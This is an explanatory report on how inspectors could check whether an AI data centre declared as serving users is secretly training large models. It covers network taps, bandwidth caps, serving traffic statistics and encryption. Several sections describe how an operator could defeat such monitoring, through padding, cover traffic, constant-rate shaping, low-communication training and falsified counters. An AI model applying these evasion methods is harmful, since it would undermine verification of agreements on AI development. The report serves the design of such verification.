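# Padded and cover traffic in AI data centres: judging whether a cluster that claims to serve users is doing so

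## The question and the basic concepts

Padding and cover traffic are dummy data that a sender adds to real communications so that someone watching the link learns less from the size and timing of the traffic. Military signallers and, later, privacy engineers developed both techniques. They matter to AI governance because researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict very large training runs but still let data centres answer users' requests. Network traffic is one of the few things an outsider could measure to tell which of the two a site is doing, so an operator who trained in secret would have a reason to make the site's traffic look like that of an ordinary chatbot service.

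The operator of a data centre declares that the site does only serving, also called inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. An inspector acting for the other parties to the agreement has to test that declaration using records of how much data crossed certain links, when, and between which machines. The test is difficult because the operator controls the machines that produced the traffic and knows that someone is measuring it.

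### How serving and training load a network

A user's request reaches the data centre as text, which software there splits into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in a working memory called the key-value cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the chips run the whole model once for every token written and add the result to the cache each time. Most chat services send each token to the user as soon as it is generated. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is an inefficient way to send text, because each token is sent inside a formatting wrapper much larger than itself. Even so, the amount of data leaving the building is tiny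 compared with the computation that produced it.

Serving therefore creates external traffic (data passing between the site and the outside world), and its pattern depends on the users. Requests start at unrelated moments, vary greatly in length and overlap. Internal traffic, between machines inside the site, can also be heavy. A large model does not fit on one chip, so operators spread it over a pod (a group of tightly linked chips, such as a rack of 72), and the chips in the pod exchange intermediate results for every token. Some services also process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, which requires sending the cache from the first set to the second. But pods that answer different users need to exchange little data with each other.

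Training computes new weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. In pre-training, the long first stage, each machine takes a different slice of a large body of text, has the model predict each next token, and works out how every weight should change to reduce the errors. This set of proposed changes is called the gradient. The machines then combine their gradients, a step called gradient synchronization, and all apply the same update before starting on the next slice. A large run repeats this process many thousands of times over weeks or months. Usually no machine moves on until the exchange has finished, so thousands of chips switch between computing and communicating at the same time, in a regular cycle. Very little data needs to cross the site's boundary during training, because the text can be brought in beforehand and the only product is a file of weights.

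The pulse also appears in power measurements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive power meter mounted off the chip can detect synchronous training hidden inside a workload declared as inference.

Serving tends to produce a modest, irregular flow across the site's boundary and heavy traffic within pods, while pre-training produces almost nothing at the boundary and large, rhythmic exchanges between pods. These patterns differ more because of engineering convenience than necessity, and some work already falls between them. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many trial answers and a program adjusts the weights according to their scores. Much of the computing goes into generating tokens, as in serving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a rule on the size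 of pre-training runs as its example of what to verify, but acknowledges that future agreements may also have to cover post-training and inference.

### Metadata and content

Every message on a network has content and metadata. The content is the prompt, the answer or, during training, the gradients. The metadata includes the message's size, its timing, and the addresses of the sender and receiver. Encryption hides the content but leaves most of the metadata visible, so someone tapping an encrypted connection can often still guess what kind of activity it carries.

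If an inspector examines only metadata, the operator does not have to reveal users' conversations or the weights of its models, which may be commercial or state secrets, and the inspector can process the sizes and times with little computation. But the inspector must infer what the chips were computing from how much data moved and when, and many different computations can produce similar totals.

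An inspector can hold an operator to a record of its messages without first reading them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a device on the network link, called a tap, that records message headers and a hash of each message's contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data. The same data always yields the same hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from it or produce different data that matches. The operator keeps the contents. If the inspector later challenges a record, the operator must produce data that fits the hash, so it cannot invent a different history.

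### Padding, cover traffic and shaping

Padding, in the strict sense, is dummy data added to real traffic to hide its sizes or timing. A sender might pad every message to the same length, so that short and long answers look alike. Cover traffic consists of whole dummy messages or sessions, which keep an observer from telling when real ones occur, or whether any occur at all. Constant-rate shaping goes furthest, because the sender always transmits at one fixed rate, delaying real data when there is too much and adding dummy data when there is too little. An observer who cannot read the content sees only a constant flow of traffic.

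Engineers measure the burden of padding and cover traffic mainly by bandwidth overhead, the number of dummy bytes divided by the number of real ones. A link that carries one gigabyte of real data and two of dummy data has an overhead of 2, or 200 per cent. The ratio leaves out added delay, which can matter more when users are waiting for an answer.

These methods come from military signals practice. Early in the radio age, armies learned that an enemy who could not break their ciphers could still count messages, locate transmitters and infer from a rise in traffic that an attack was near. They began to keep encrypted circuits busy when there was nothing to send, and to transmit dummy messages. In 1944 the Allies simulated the radio traffic of an entire army group in south-east England to mislead the Germans about where the invasion of France would come. Computer scientists took up the problem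 in the 1980s, when designing anonymous electronic mail. Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is visiting which website by relaying connections through several machines, packs data into cells of equal size, but its designers declined to run full constant-rate cover traffic, largely because of the extra bandwidth it would use. People who pad traffic on such systems are usually protecting their privacy from surveillance, whereas in a data-centre inspection the party being inspected would control the padding.

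These methods add or rearrange traffic, but a cluster can also disguise its work by reducing traffic, as signallers did with radio silence. In low-communication training, groups of machines work separately for many steps and synchronize only rarely. An inspector has to distinguish added from reduced traffic because they weaken different evidence. Added traffic can fill quiet hours and blur a pulse, which undermines any test based on patterns, including one that only looks for a plausible amount of user activity. It cannot reduce the total, so under a bandwidth cap, an enforced upper limit on the data a pod may send or receive per unit of time, dummy data only uses up the allowance. Reduced traffic weakens evidence based on volume but does not create the user activity that a serving site ought to have. An inspector should expect both together, since a run that communicates less also needs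 less padding to cover it.

A further drawback of dummy data for the sender is that a tap can fingerprint it like any other data, and the inspector can then ask what it was. Cankaya and Kryś's group similarly argue that once the tap has hashed the unverifiable material in outgoing messages, such as temperature readings or random identifiers, it is simple to check whether there is too much of it. How far this helps depends on whether the inspector may ask about content at all, and researchers disagree about that.

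### Caps, content checks and the doubts about both

One group of proposals relies on traffic volume. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on interconnect bandwidth especially promising for classifying what chips are doing. A set of chips would keep its fast internal links, but its connection to everything else could carry only the tokens of a text service and not the gradients of a large distributed training run. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring of the hardware, but would not have to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would probably suffice. The rule would appeal to governments because it is easy to state and checking it exposes almost no secrets. A cap also directly limits the operator's capacity to train, whereas a classifier only estimates what has happened. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent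 scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists tamper-detecting bandwidth monitors and power meters among the devices that operators could retrofit, but notes that such devices cannot attest to the computation itself.

Others hold that only content gives strong assurance. They want a tap to capture a fingerprint of everything, so that the inspector can pick records at random and have trusted machines run them again to see whether the declared model really produces the recorded output. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that coarse quantities such as the split between training and inference will not be enough to guard against covert development or deployment. His argument is strong partly because the rules he has in mind include a list of approved models and a list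 of forbidden uses, and no measurement of volume could show that an approved model had been put to a forbidden use. If an agreement only restricts large training runs, checking content adds less than his paper suggests, but it still adds something, because a site that stays under its cap may be doing something other than what it declared. The stronger check needs a great deal of machinery that does not yet exist at scale, above all a computing facility that both sides trust with secret data. Scher and Thiergart, who also discuss re-running workloads, call that requirement "a tall order".

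A third group doubts that the difference between the two kinds of traffic will last. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with minimal loss of efficiency. This is one of four deliberately pessimistic assumptions meant to make their proposals robust, so it is not evidence that such training already works at the frontier. But people who favour caps share the worry. Scher and Thiergart name distributed training among the core difficulties of verification, and warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They add that developers would concentrate their runs in a few large centres if there were no restrictions, whereas a ban would push cheats towards the scattered methods that are hardest to detect. If training can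 run over a narrow enough link, a cap that permits serving will permit training too. How narrow the link can be is an empirical question, and the answer changes as training methods improve.

### Who has proposed such checks, and where the talks stand

The research is recent. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to verify rules on large training runs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, surveyed ten ways to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centres, from satellite images and customs records to inspections and reporting by the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arranged the options into six largely independent layers, one of them network taps, and concluded that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research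 on them advances substantially. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for an agreement that would allow serving and restrict training, and notes that it would require a way to tell the two apart on monitored hardware.

Governments might want such checks for the same reason they want arms control inspections. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, since it could fall behind. Reliable inspection makes some agreements possible that trust alone would not support. The closest precedent for watching a data centre's boundary is probably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet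 missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They also say the comparison has limits, because the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a particular missile, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI methods also change every six to twenty-four months, so inspection rules would need constant revision, which the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 have largely not needed.

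As of late November 2026, the United States and China have no such AI agreement in force. In September they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which contains nothing about limits on training or inspectors in data centres. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent reported an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US,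 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

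## Where an inspector can watch the network

Bandwidth caps and content fingerprints both need an instrument on a particular link, and the choice of link determines which of the operator's claims an inspector can check. Traffic between a chip and the outside world passes through every level of the data centre's network, but internal traffic often stays at the lower levels. Two chips in one rack, for example, can exchange data without any of it leaving the rack. An instrument misses any traffic that stays below its own level. An inspector can generally learn more about the computation from links closer to the chips, but those links are harder to reach.

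### Carriers outside the site

The telecommunications companies that connect a site already measure the traffic they carry, for billing and capacity planning. Their routers commonly keep flow records, which list the two addresses of a connection, when it started and ended, and how many bytes it moved, though busy routers often sample only a fraction of the traffic. An inspector could use these records to check whether a site declared as a public service exchanges roughly the declared volume of data with outside users. The records might also show a heavy, sustained flow between two of the operator's sites, which would be a reason to ask whether the sites were training one model together. The records are independent of the operator, but less so when the operator is a state that can give the carrier orders.

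Large AI companies run their own long-distance networks and hand traffic over to carriers in many cities, so a carrier may record only the combined traffic of many sites and services. Companies also lease bare fibre between their buildings, and the carrier doesn't measure traffic on those lines. An inspector can't tell from a flow record whether a request came from a customer or from a rented machine acting for the operator. Carrier data can therefore reveal a site with less traffic than its declaration implies, but not one whose operator fills the line with dummy sessions.

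### The building's edge

The wider network, however complicated, reaches the building over a small number of fibre uplinks. In an April 2026 research note, Cankaya recommends that inspectors start there. The uplinks carry users' prompts and the model's answers, along with administrators' logins, monitoring data and the scripts that start jobs. He argues that if inspectors could capture and check all of this traffic perfectly, they would need no other taps, because the operator must send instructions in and bring results out.

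Cankaya and colleagues concede that a tap at the network edge does not directly prevent hidden computation and only makes it harder for the operator to take the results out. Counting bytes does not achieve even that. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips serving a language model at full load would send out about 600 gigabits per second. A one-terabyte file of weights equals about thirteen seconds of that traffic, so a volume meter would hardly register it. Measuring volume at the edge can reveal a service with too few users for its size, and adding fingerprints can also reveal unexplained files and dummy data. An inspector there still cannot see training behind a busy, genuine service until the weights leave.

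Edge taps are cheap. Cankaya had no data on the actual mix of traffic at such a site, so he multiplied his traffic estimate by a hundred to allow for everything other than chatbot answers. He still needed only about 300 optical modules and 150 reprogrammable processing chips, at a total of $885,000. He compares this with the AI company xAI's Colossus 1, a 200,000-chip data centre that cost about $9.3 billion, and the taps come to just under 0.01 per cent of that. The estimate covers only parts and leaves out the guards, cameras and inspections needed to establish that no other cable leaves the building.

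### Passive and active taps

A passive tap on optical fibre is a piece of glass that diverts a small share of the light, typically 5 or 10 per cent, to the inspector's instrument. It adds no delay and cannot alter the data, but it reduces the light reaching the receiver, and modern links have little to spare. Cankaya calculates that the single-mode fibre that usually joins pods can tolerate such a splitter, while the cheaper multimode fibre common inside pods mostly cannot. Meta's published measurements of its own data centres show that received light varies widely from link to link. Cankaya infers from them that even half a decibel of extra loss, roughly what a 10 per cent splitter causes, would measurably raise the number of failures across a large site.

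An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it. It works on any kind of link and can rewrite message headers or delay packets to stop the two sides from hiding messages in the headers or timing. It also adds delay, which Cankaya thinks is acceptable at the edge, where users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, but not between chips that work in step. The bigger problem is that the tap can break. He puts the revenue of one 256-chip pod at around $100,000 a day, all of which stops if the only line out of the pod fails, so an active tap needs spare hardware standing by.

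### The storage network

AI chips fetch models and data from banks of drives, often over a separate network. A tap on that network shows which models the operator loads, which datasets its machines read, and when they save checkpoints, the copies of partly trained weights that let a run resume after a fault. A serving site loads a model and then mostly leaves it in the chips' memory, while pre-training repeatedly writes large files of similar size. Dummy sessions at the edge don't change what the machines read and write, so this evidence is useful even when the operator pads its traffic.

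If the operator loads a declared model and then uses it for undeclared work, traffic on the storage network looks normal. The storage network also doesn't carry data that stays on drives inside the computing servers, so inspectors would have to know which drives those servers contain. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of how to keep data from bypassing taps, notes that opening a server can reveal undeclared drives but causes some downtime.

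Storage traffic comes in bursts. Cankaya cites figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose file system peaks at about 40 gigabytes per second but averages about 3. He proposes that several pods share a set of taps, which would require the operator not to run all its storage links at full speed at once. In his main text he estimates that these taps would add 0.3 to 0.5 per cent to the site's cost, but in his detailed calculation he gets 0.6 to 0.75 per cent, or more if the site first has to replace its optical modules. Both estimates are many times the cost of tapping the edge but small compared with the price of the chips.

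### Optical links between pods

The links between pods carry gradient synchronization, so they offer the most direct network evidence of large training runs. Scher and Thiergart would cap the bandwidth of these links, and they propose random inspections, security cameras and checks on the supply of cables to make sure that nobody has installed a faster link than the approved one.

Heavy traffic between pods does not prove training, because a service that splits its work between a prompt pod and an answer pod has to send the key-value cache from one to the other. MIRI suggests treating such a pair as a single unit. It estimates that a pod serving by itself needs only single-digit gigabits per second in and out. An inspector who wanted to rely on low traffic between units would have to agree with the operator in advance on the boundaries of each unit.

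Inspectors could not record all of this traffic. Cankaya puts the capacity of the outward links of one 256-chip pod at about 205 terabits per second, and Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on internal links would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Cankaya proposes placing a splitter on every link and having an optical switch connect one link at a time, at random, to the recording equipment, so that the operator cannot predict which link the inspector is reading. He estimates that capturing 0.01 per cent of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2 per cent of the pod's $12 million price. Extending this to the optical links within a pod often means replacing modules and fibre, which raises the estimate to about 1.5 per cent.

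Random sampling works well for checking content, because a captured piece of a gradient is practically unique and an inspector can compare it with the training run the operator declared. It is a poor way to look for rhythm in the traffic, because equipment that reads one link in 256 at any moment cannot show that all the links burst together. To detect that, the inspector needs a continuous byte count on every link, which produces far less data than a full recording but requires much more hardware than the sampling scheme provides.

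The bigger gap is inside large pods. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, into a single pod, and Cankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could finish inside one without its traffic crossing a tap placed only between pods. Google's fibres are also especially hard to split, because they carry light in both directions at the same wavelength and its optical switches already use up much of the loss the signal can tolerate. At such a site, inspectors would have to rely on evidence from the edge and the storage network unless they could persuade the operator to refit the pod.

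### Copper inside the rack

Over distances of a few metres, engineers join chips with copper cables, as in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, because copper is cheaper than optics. A tap cannot split an electrical signal as it can split light, so it has to receive the signal, reconstruct the data from a heavily degraded waveform and send it on.

Cankaya describes two ways to copy the traffic inside a rack. The maker of the rack's switches could add a port that copies a sample of the traffic. This would cause no delay but would need the maker's cooperation, because nobody else can modify its chips. Alternatively, engineers could insert signal-repeating chips into the cables and copy the traffic there, which adds around 60 nanoseconds at each step and depends on the makers of those chips instead. He expects either approach to be expensive and complex, and to take at least a year before manufacturing could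 begin. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that the strongest taps close to the chip would require new hardware designs, because Nvidia's links are proprietary and the memory sits in the same package as the chip.

A copper tap would expose training confined to one rack, which instruments further out cannot record directly. The need for such taps will grow, because Nvidia plans a rack-scale system of 576 chips that Cankaya believes could pre-train, on its own, a model that counted as frontier in April 2026. MIRI describes the inspector's choice as how small to draw the perimeter. Watching every rack costs more than watching every pod, but the groups of chips that can communicate unobserved are smaller.

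### Encryption and who holds the keys

Users' connections to an AI service are encrypted, and what an inspector can learn depends on where the traffic is decrypted. In the April note, Cankaya says companies typically decrypt users' traffic at their own relay points nearer the users, so data crossing the boundary of the data centre is often already readable. Two months later, Cankaya's group wrote that modern systems encrypt traffic on internal routes too, so it reaches the building as ciphertext and a gateway inside decrypts it. They therefore place the tap just behind the gateway. Companies probably differ, so an inspector should find out where traffic is decrypted at each site before choosing where to tap.

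The choice of where to tap matters less if the inspector only measures traffic volume, though encryption can still hide the number of users. If a company combines thousands of conversations into a few long-lived encrypted connections between its relay points and the data centre, a tap in front of the gateway shows only those few connections.

The operator normally holds the encryption keys. If a tap has fingerprinted ciphertext, the operator can keep each session's key and give it to a trusted checking facility after the session ends, when the key no longer protects anything live. The operator cannot do this under confidential computing, because the hardware hides data and keys even from whoever runs the machine. Cankaya describes confidential computing as mainly a direction Nvidia has taken, and says that the interconnects between Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips were unencrypted as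 of April 2026.

The conflict may grow, however, because the same features protect model weights from theft. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a workshop of about forty people working on treaty verification found that encrypted traffic might become a point of conflict with Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing keys only to chips that the operator can supervise, or leaving confidential computing switched off in normal operation. The operator would then give up some security against third parties to allow inspection.

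### Resolution in time

Timing evidence is limited by the time resolution of the instrument that records it. Suppose that a link carries 400 gigabits per second for the first tenth of every second and is silent for the rest. A meter that reports an average every 15 seconds covers 15 bursts each time, so it shows a steady 40 gigabits per second, just as it would for a link that really carried traffic at that constant rate. An inspector relying on this meter would miss pulses that might have indicated training, even if the operator had done nothing to disguise them.

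An instrument generally has to take at least two readings per cycle to show that the cycle exists, and several more to show its shape. Fifteen-second averages can reveal the daily rise and fall of user traffic, or perhaps the saving of a large checkpoint, but not a synchronization every second or two. They do preserve totals, so a slow meter is adequate for checking a cap on the data a pod may exchange in an hour. An inspector should therefore get the averaging interval with any traffic figure, and should not treat a smooth line from a slow meter as evidence of whether the traffic has a rhythm.

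Cankaya lists commercial taps with better clocks. These taps, built to record stock-market trading, time-stamp packets to the nanosecond, and in one case to 100 picoseconds. To compare links, the taps' clocks must also agree with each other to within less than the length of a burst, or simultaneous bursts will appear to happen at different times.

Some inspection equipment can erase timing. Cankaya's group propose a gateway device for the edge that holds outgoing packets briefly, for 10 milliseconds in their example, and releases them on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal by varying the gaps between packets. Any instrument further out, including a carrier's, then cannot measure the original spacing at that scale. The inspector would have to record the timing before the packets reach the device's buffer.

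### Counters on the operator's own machines

Switches, network cards and AI chips keep running totals of the bytes they handle, and operators' monitoring software collects these totals every few seconds or minutes. The totals are available at every level of the network, including copper links that are hard to tap, and take almost no effort to read. With an honest operator, they would be the inspector's best source.

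But the operator administers the machines, so it can alter the monitoring software, the firmware that does the counting or the stored history. An inspector who reads a dashboard sees only what the operator's systems send. Comparing the counts at the two ends of a link does not help much when the operator controls both.

One partial remedy is attestation, a procedure by which a chip proves cryptographically to an outsider that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, notes that network chips can already do this, and proposes extending the existing patchwork of such technologies to cover an entire data centre. Even if a device is genuine, a figure could be altered before it reaches the inspector. To show that it wasn't, the chip would have to sign each reading, and the inspector would have to trust the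 chip's manufacturer, which may be a company from the country under inspection. A simpler precaution is to install independent taps on a few links, chosen without notice, and compare their readings with the operator's figures. One clear mismatch would discredit the rest of those figures. Agreement would support the figures for links that can be tapped, but the inspector would still have to take the operator's word for the copper links.

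### What the operator has to lose

Operators have good reasons to refuse monitoring instruments on their networks. Model weights cross the storage network, customers' conversations cross the network edge, and gradients could reveal how a company trains its models. Baker and colleagues warn that taps could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and that it would be difficult to show that they don't.

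The main reply is that the inspector receives only hashes and times, while the operator stores the contents. Cankaya's group estimates that a 100,000-chip site sending out text in the most wasteful format would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the site. Hashing protects short messages poorly. A message of one token has only about 200,000 possible values, so an inspector could hash them all and find the match. Cankaya's group recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or fingerprinting many messages together, which makes guessing impractical.

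The operator can also check what the tap sends to the inspector. Cankaya's design puts a passive splitter on the line between them, giving the operator a copy of every bit sent. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else has gone out. An active tap could in principle edit traffic, so the operator adds splitters on both sides of it and compares the copies. Neither party then has to trust the other's chips. Baker and colleagues add that both sides should use the same simple, published designs, that the operator should scan the devices and take a random sample of them apart, and that tamper-evident cases should protect the inspector's interests.

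This reply is convincing at the edge of the network but less so deeper inside, because hashes only work if the operator can later reproduce the data exactly. Nobody can store all the traffic between pods, and recalculating it often gives results that differ in the last few digits, which changes the hash completely. For those links, Cankaya suggests that the taps might keep the sampled data itself. The inspector's equipment would then hold fragments of real gradients, and the operator would depend on the device's seals and limited connections to protect them. Even timestamped hashes reveal how busy a service is, which a company may regard as a trade secret.

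None of this equipment has yet been shown to work in a data centre under inspection. Cankaya's group say their gateway still needs empirical validation, and engineers at the workshop were still deciding between ready-made programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and custom circuits, which are more secure. Cankaya expects a worldwide agreement to start with edge taps, add storage taps within months or a year, and add taps between pods over several years, because manufacturers of optical switches and modules already struggle to meet demand.

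The table lists the claims that each observation point can help an inspector confirm, and gives Cankaya's cost estimates as shares of the site's cost.

| Observation point | Claims it can support | What it leaves open | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers' records | The site exchanges roughly the declared amount of data with outside addresses | Private fibre, all internal work, whether the users are real | No estimate |
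| Uplinks, volume only | Total data in and out matches the declared service | Small but important files, training behind a busy service | Below 0.01% |
| Uplinks with fingerprints | The operator can account for the data that entered and left | Internal work whose results stay inside | Below 0.01% |
| Storage network | The machines loaded only declared models and datasets, and saved no undeclared checkpoints | Undeclared use of declared models, data on drives inside servers | 0.3–0.75%, more with new modules |
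| Optical links between pods | Pods kept to a bandwidth cap and did not synchronize gradients on a large scale | Training inside a single pod, including pods of 9,000 chips | About 0.2%, up to 1.5% for links within pods |
| Copper links in a rack | The chips in a rack did not train a model together | Work on a single chip | No estimate; needs a vendor's help |
| Operator's own counters | Traffic at any level fits the declaration, if the counters are honest | Whether they are honest | Almost nothing |

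## What the traffic of a real AI service looks like

An instrument at the network edge records the time and size of each message. To judge these records, the inspector needs to know what traffic honest services produce. The best evidence is request traces, logs that cloud companies and researchers release to help engineers design faster serving systems. A trace typically gives each request's arrival time and the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, but not the text.

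*BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.31 million requests over 213 days from a regional provider with more than 3,000 users, which built its services on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud over four months. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.48 billion requests from a global marketplace where customers choose among more than 60 models. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) released a full year of requests, 6.12 billion in total, from a platform hosting thousands of models. Shorter traces are less useful to an inspector. The one published with Mooncake, a Chinese serving system, covers a single hour, so it can't show how traffic changes over a day. None of these traces comes from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini,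 so they are only a rough guide to the sites that an agreement would most concern.

### Random and bursty arrivals

If many users act independently at a steady average rate, their requests arrive as a Poisson process, in which most gaps between requests are short and a few are long. Real streams are often more uneven. The usual measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. It is 0 for a perfectly regular stream and 1 for a Poisson process, and engineers call a stream with a CV above 1 bursty.

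Each of the three streams below contains nine requests in eight seconds, so a meter that only counts requests or bytes over the whole period cannot tell them apart.

| Stream | Gaps between requests, in seconds | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisson-like | 0.5, 1.7, 0.1, 0.8, 3.3, 0.1, 1.2, 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bursty | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 3.7, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

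Wang and colleagues describe the gaps with a Gamma distribution, whose shape parameter α sets the burstiness (CV = 1/√α). The bursty stream in the table corresponds to an α of about 0.4. No single distribution fits every service. Xiang and colleagues found that the gaps for one of Alibaba's models fitted a Gamma distribution best and those for another a Weibull distribution, while even the Poisson assumption worked well for a third.

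They also found that burstiness varies over time and between services. Requests to Alibaba's largest general-purpose model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday, while a role-playing service showed no bursts on the day they examined. They suggest that people typing to a chatbot rarely create bursts, whereas companies' programs submit requests in batches. For one of the smaller models, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90 per cent of the requests, so a change in one large customer's activity could change the statistics of the whole service. Requests to a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, were less concentrated. The top ten of its 25,913 customers sent about half the requests, and the CV stayed close to 1, as probability theory predicts, because merging many independent streams brings the total closer to a Poisson process. An inspector should therefore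 expect traffic to look fairly random for a mass-market chatbot and bursty for a business service, and a CV near zero would be odd for either.

Comparing published coefficients of variation (CVs) can mislead an inspector, because some researchers calculate the CV from the gaps between requests, while Zhang and colleagues calculate it from the number of requests in each second. A Poisson stream averaging 100 requests a second has a CV of 1 by the first method and 0.1 by the second, so a threshold taken from one study can be meaningless in another. The CV also ignores the order of the counts. A stream that brings five requests a second for four seconds and then none for four seconds has the same CV by the second method as one that alternates between five and none each second. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the mean squared successive difference, the average of the squared changes from one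 second to the next, which is 3.6 for the first stream and 25 for the second. In their data, small models had fairly even counts that jittered from second to second, and large models that use only part of their weights for each token had bigger but smoother surges.

### Days and weeks

In most traces, traffic is heavier in the daytime, when people work. In BurstGPT, conversations peaked during working hours and fell at night and at weekends. Alibaba's requests peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Daily and weekly cycles persisted throughout the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, although the total volume and the most popular models changed a great deal.

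But requests that programs sent through the application programming interface (API), which made up about 95 per cent of BurstGPT, came in irregular surges with no daily cycle. Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in volume either, which they attribute to their platform's worldwide customers. Second-to-second jitter on that platform still varied with the time of day, and was lowest around midday and highest late at night. Flat daily volume is therefore not suspicious in a global service, but an inspector should ask about it if the operator says the site serves one country.

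GPUs, the AI chips that run the models, can stay busy at night even when network traffic is low. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 per cent of their daytime level, but GPU power fell only to 80 per cent. An inspector who expected power to follow requests closely would have suspected this site of hidden work.

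### Prompts, answers and conversations

Prompts are usually longer than answers. Nixon and colleagues' totals average about 5,850 tokens per prompt and 410 per answer. Prompt lengths have a long upper tail because some customers send whole documents. Answer lengths at Alibaba mostly followed an exponential distribution, in which about 37 per cent of answers are longer than the average and 14 per cent are longer than twice the average. An inspector with token counts could check those shares quickly, but a genuine service may not match them. One of Alibaba's smaller models didn't fit the distribution, and reasoning models produce working that averages four times the length of the answer.

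The relation between prompt length and answer length is even less dependable. Wang and colleagues found that longer prompts brought proportionally longer answers from ChatGPT, while Xiang and colleagues found only a weak link. Zhang and colleagues found that for small models the typical answer grew until prompts reached about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and then shrank by more than 60 per cent, perhaps because people who paste in long documents often want summaries. Traffic that contradicts one of these results may therefore agree with another.

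Conversations constrain traffic more tightly. A model keeps no memory between requests, so each new request normally includes the whole conversation so far. If someone sends a 1,200-token prompt, receives a 300-token answer and replies with 50 tokens, the next prompt has about 1,550 tokens. Nixon and colleagues used this arithmetic to work out which requests belonged together, without seeing any text. An inspector could do the same to check whether a declared chatbot service has a believable number of continuing conversations. Some software shortens old conversations, so not every genuine continuation will fit this pattern.

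Most conversations are short. In BurstGPT, more than 35 per cent ended after one request, and three quarters had four or fewer. Multi-turn conversations with Alibaba's reasoning model averaged 3.5 turns. The gaps between turns clustered around 100 seconds, but some were much longer.

### Agents and batch jobs

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and sending a new request after each result. Requests from agents don't follow human habits. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, automated triggers started 35.8 per cent of tasks, and these tasks were spread fairly evenly over the day. In Nixon and colleagues' trace, about half of the repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within a tenth of a second, faster than anyone can read an answer.

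A single human instruction can also set off a long chain of requests. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, logged their own use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and recorded roughly 350,000 model calls in 4,300 sessions, about 80 per session. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) describes Microsoft 365 data from a mix of research, coding, chat and office assistants, where the average is closer to nine calls per session. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that, in one day of traffic from three deployed agents, sessions spent far more time idle than working, so if an inspector finds thousands of open but idle sessions, they are not necessarily dummy ones.

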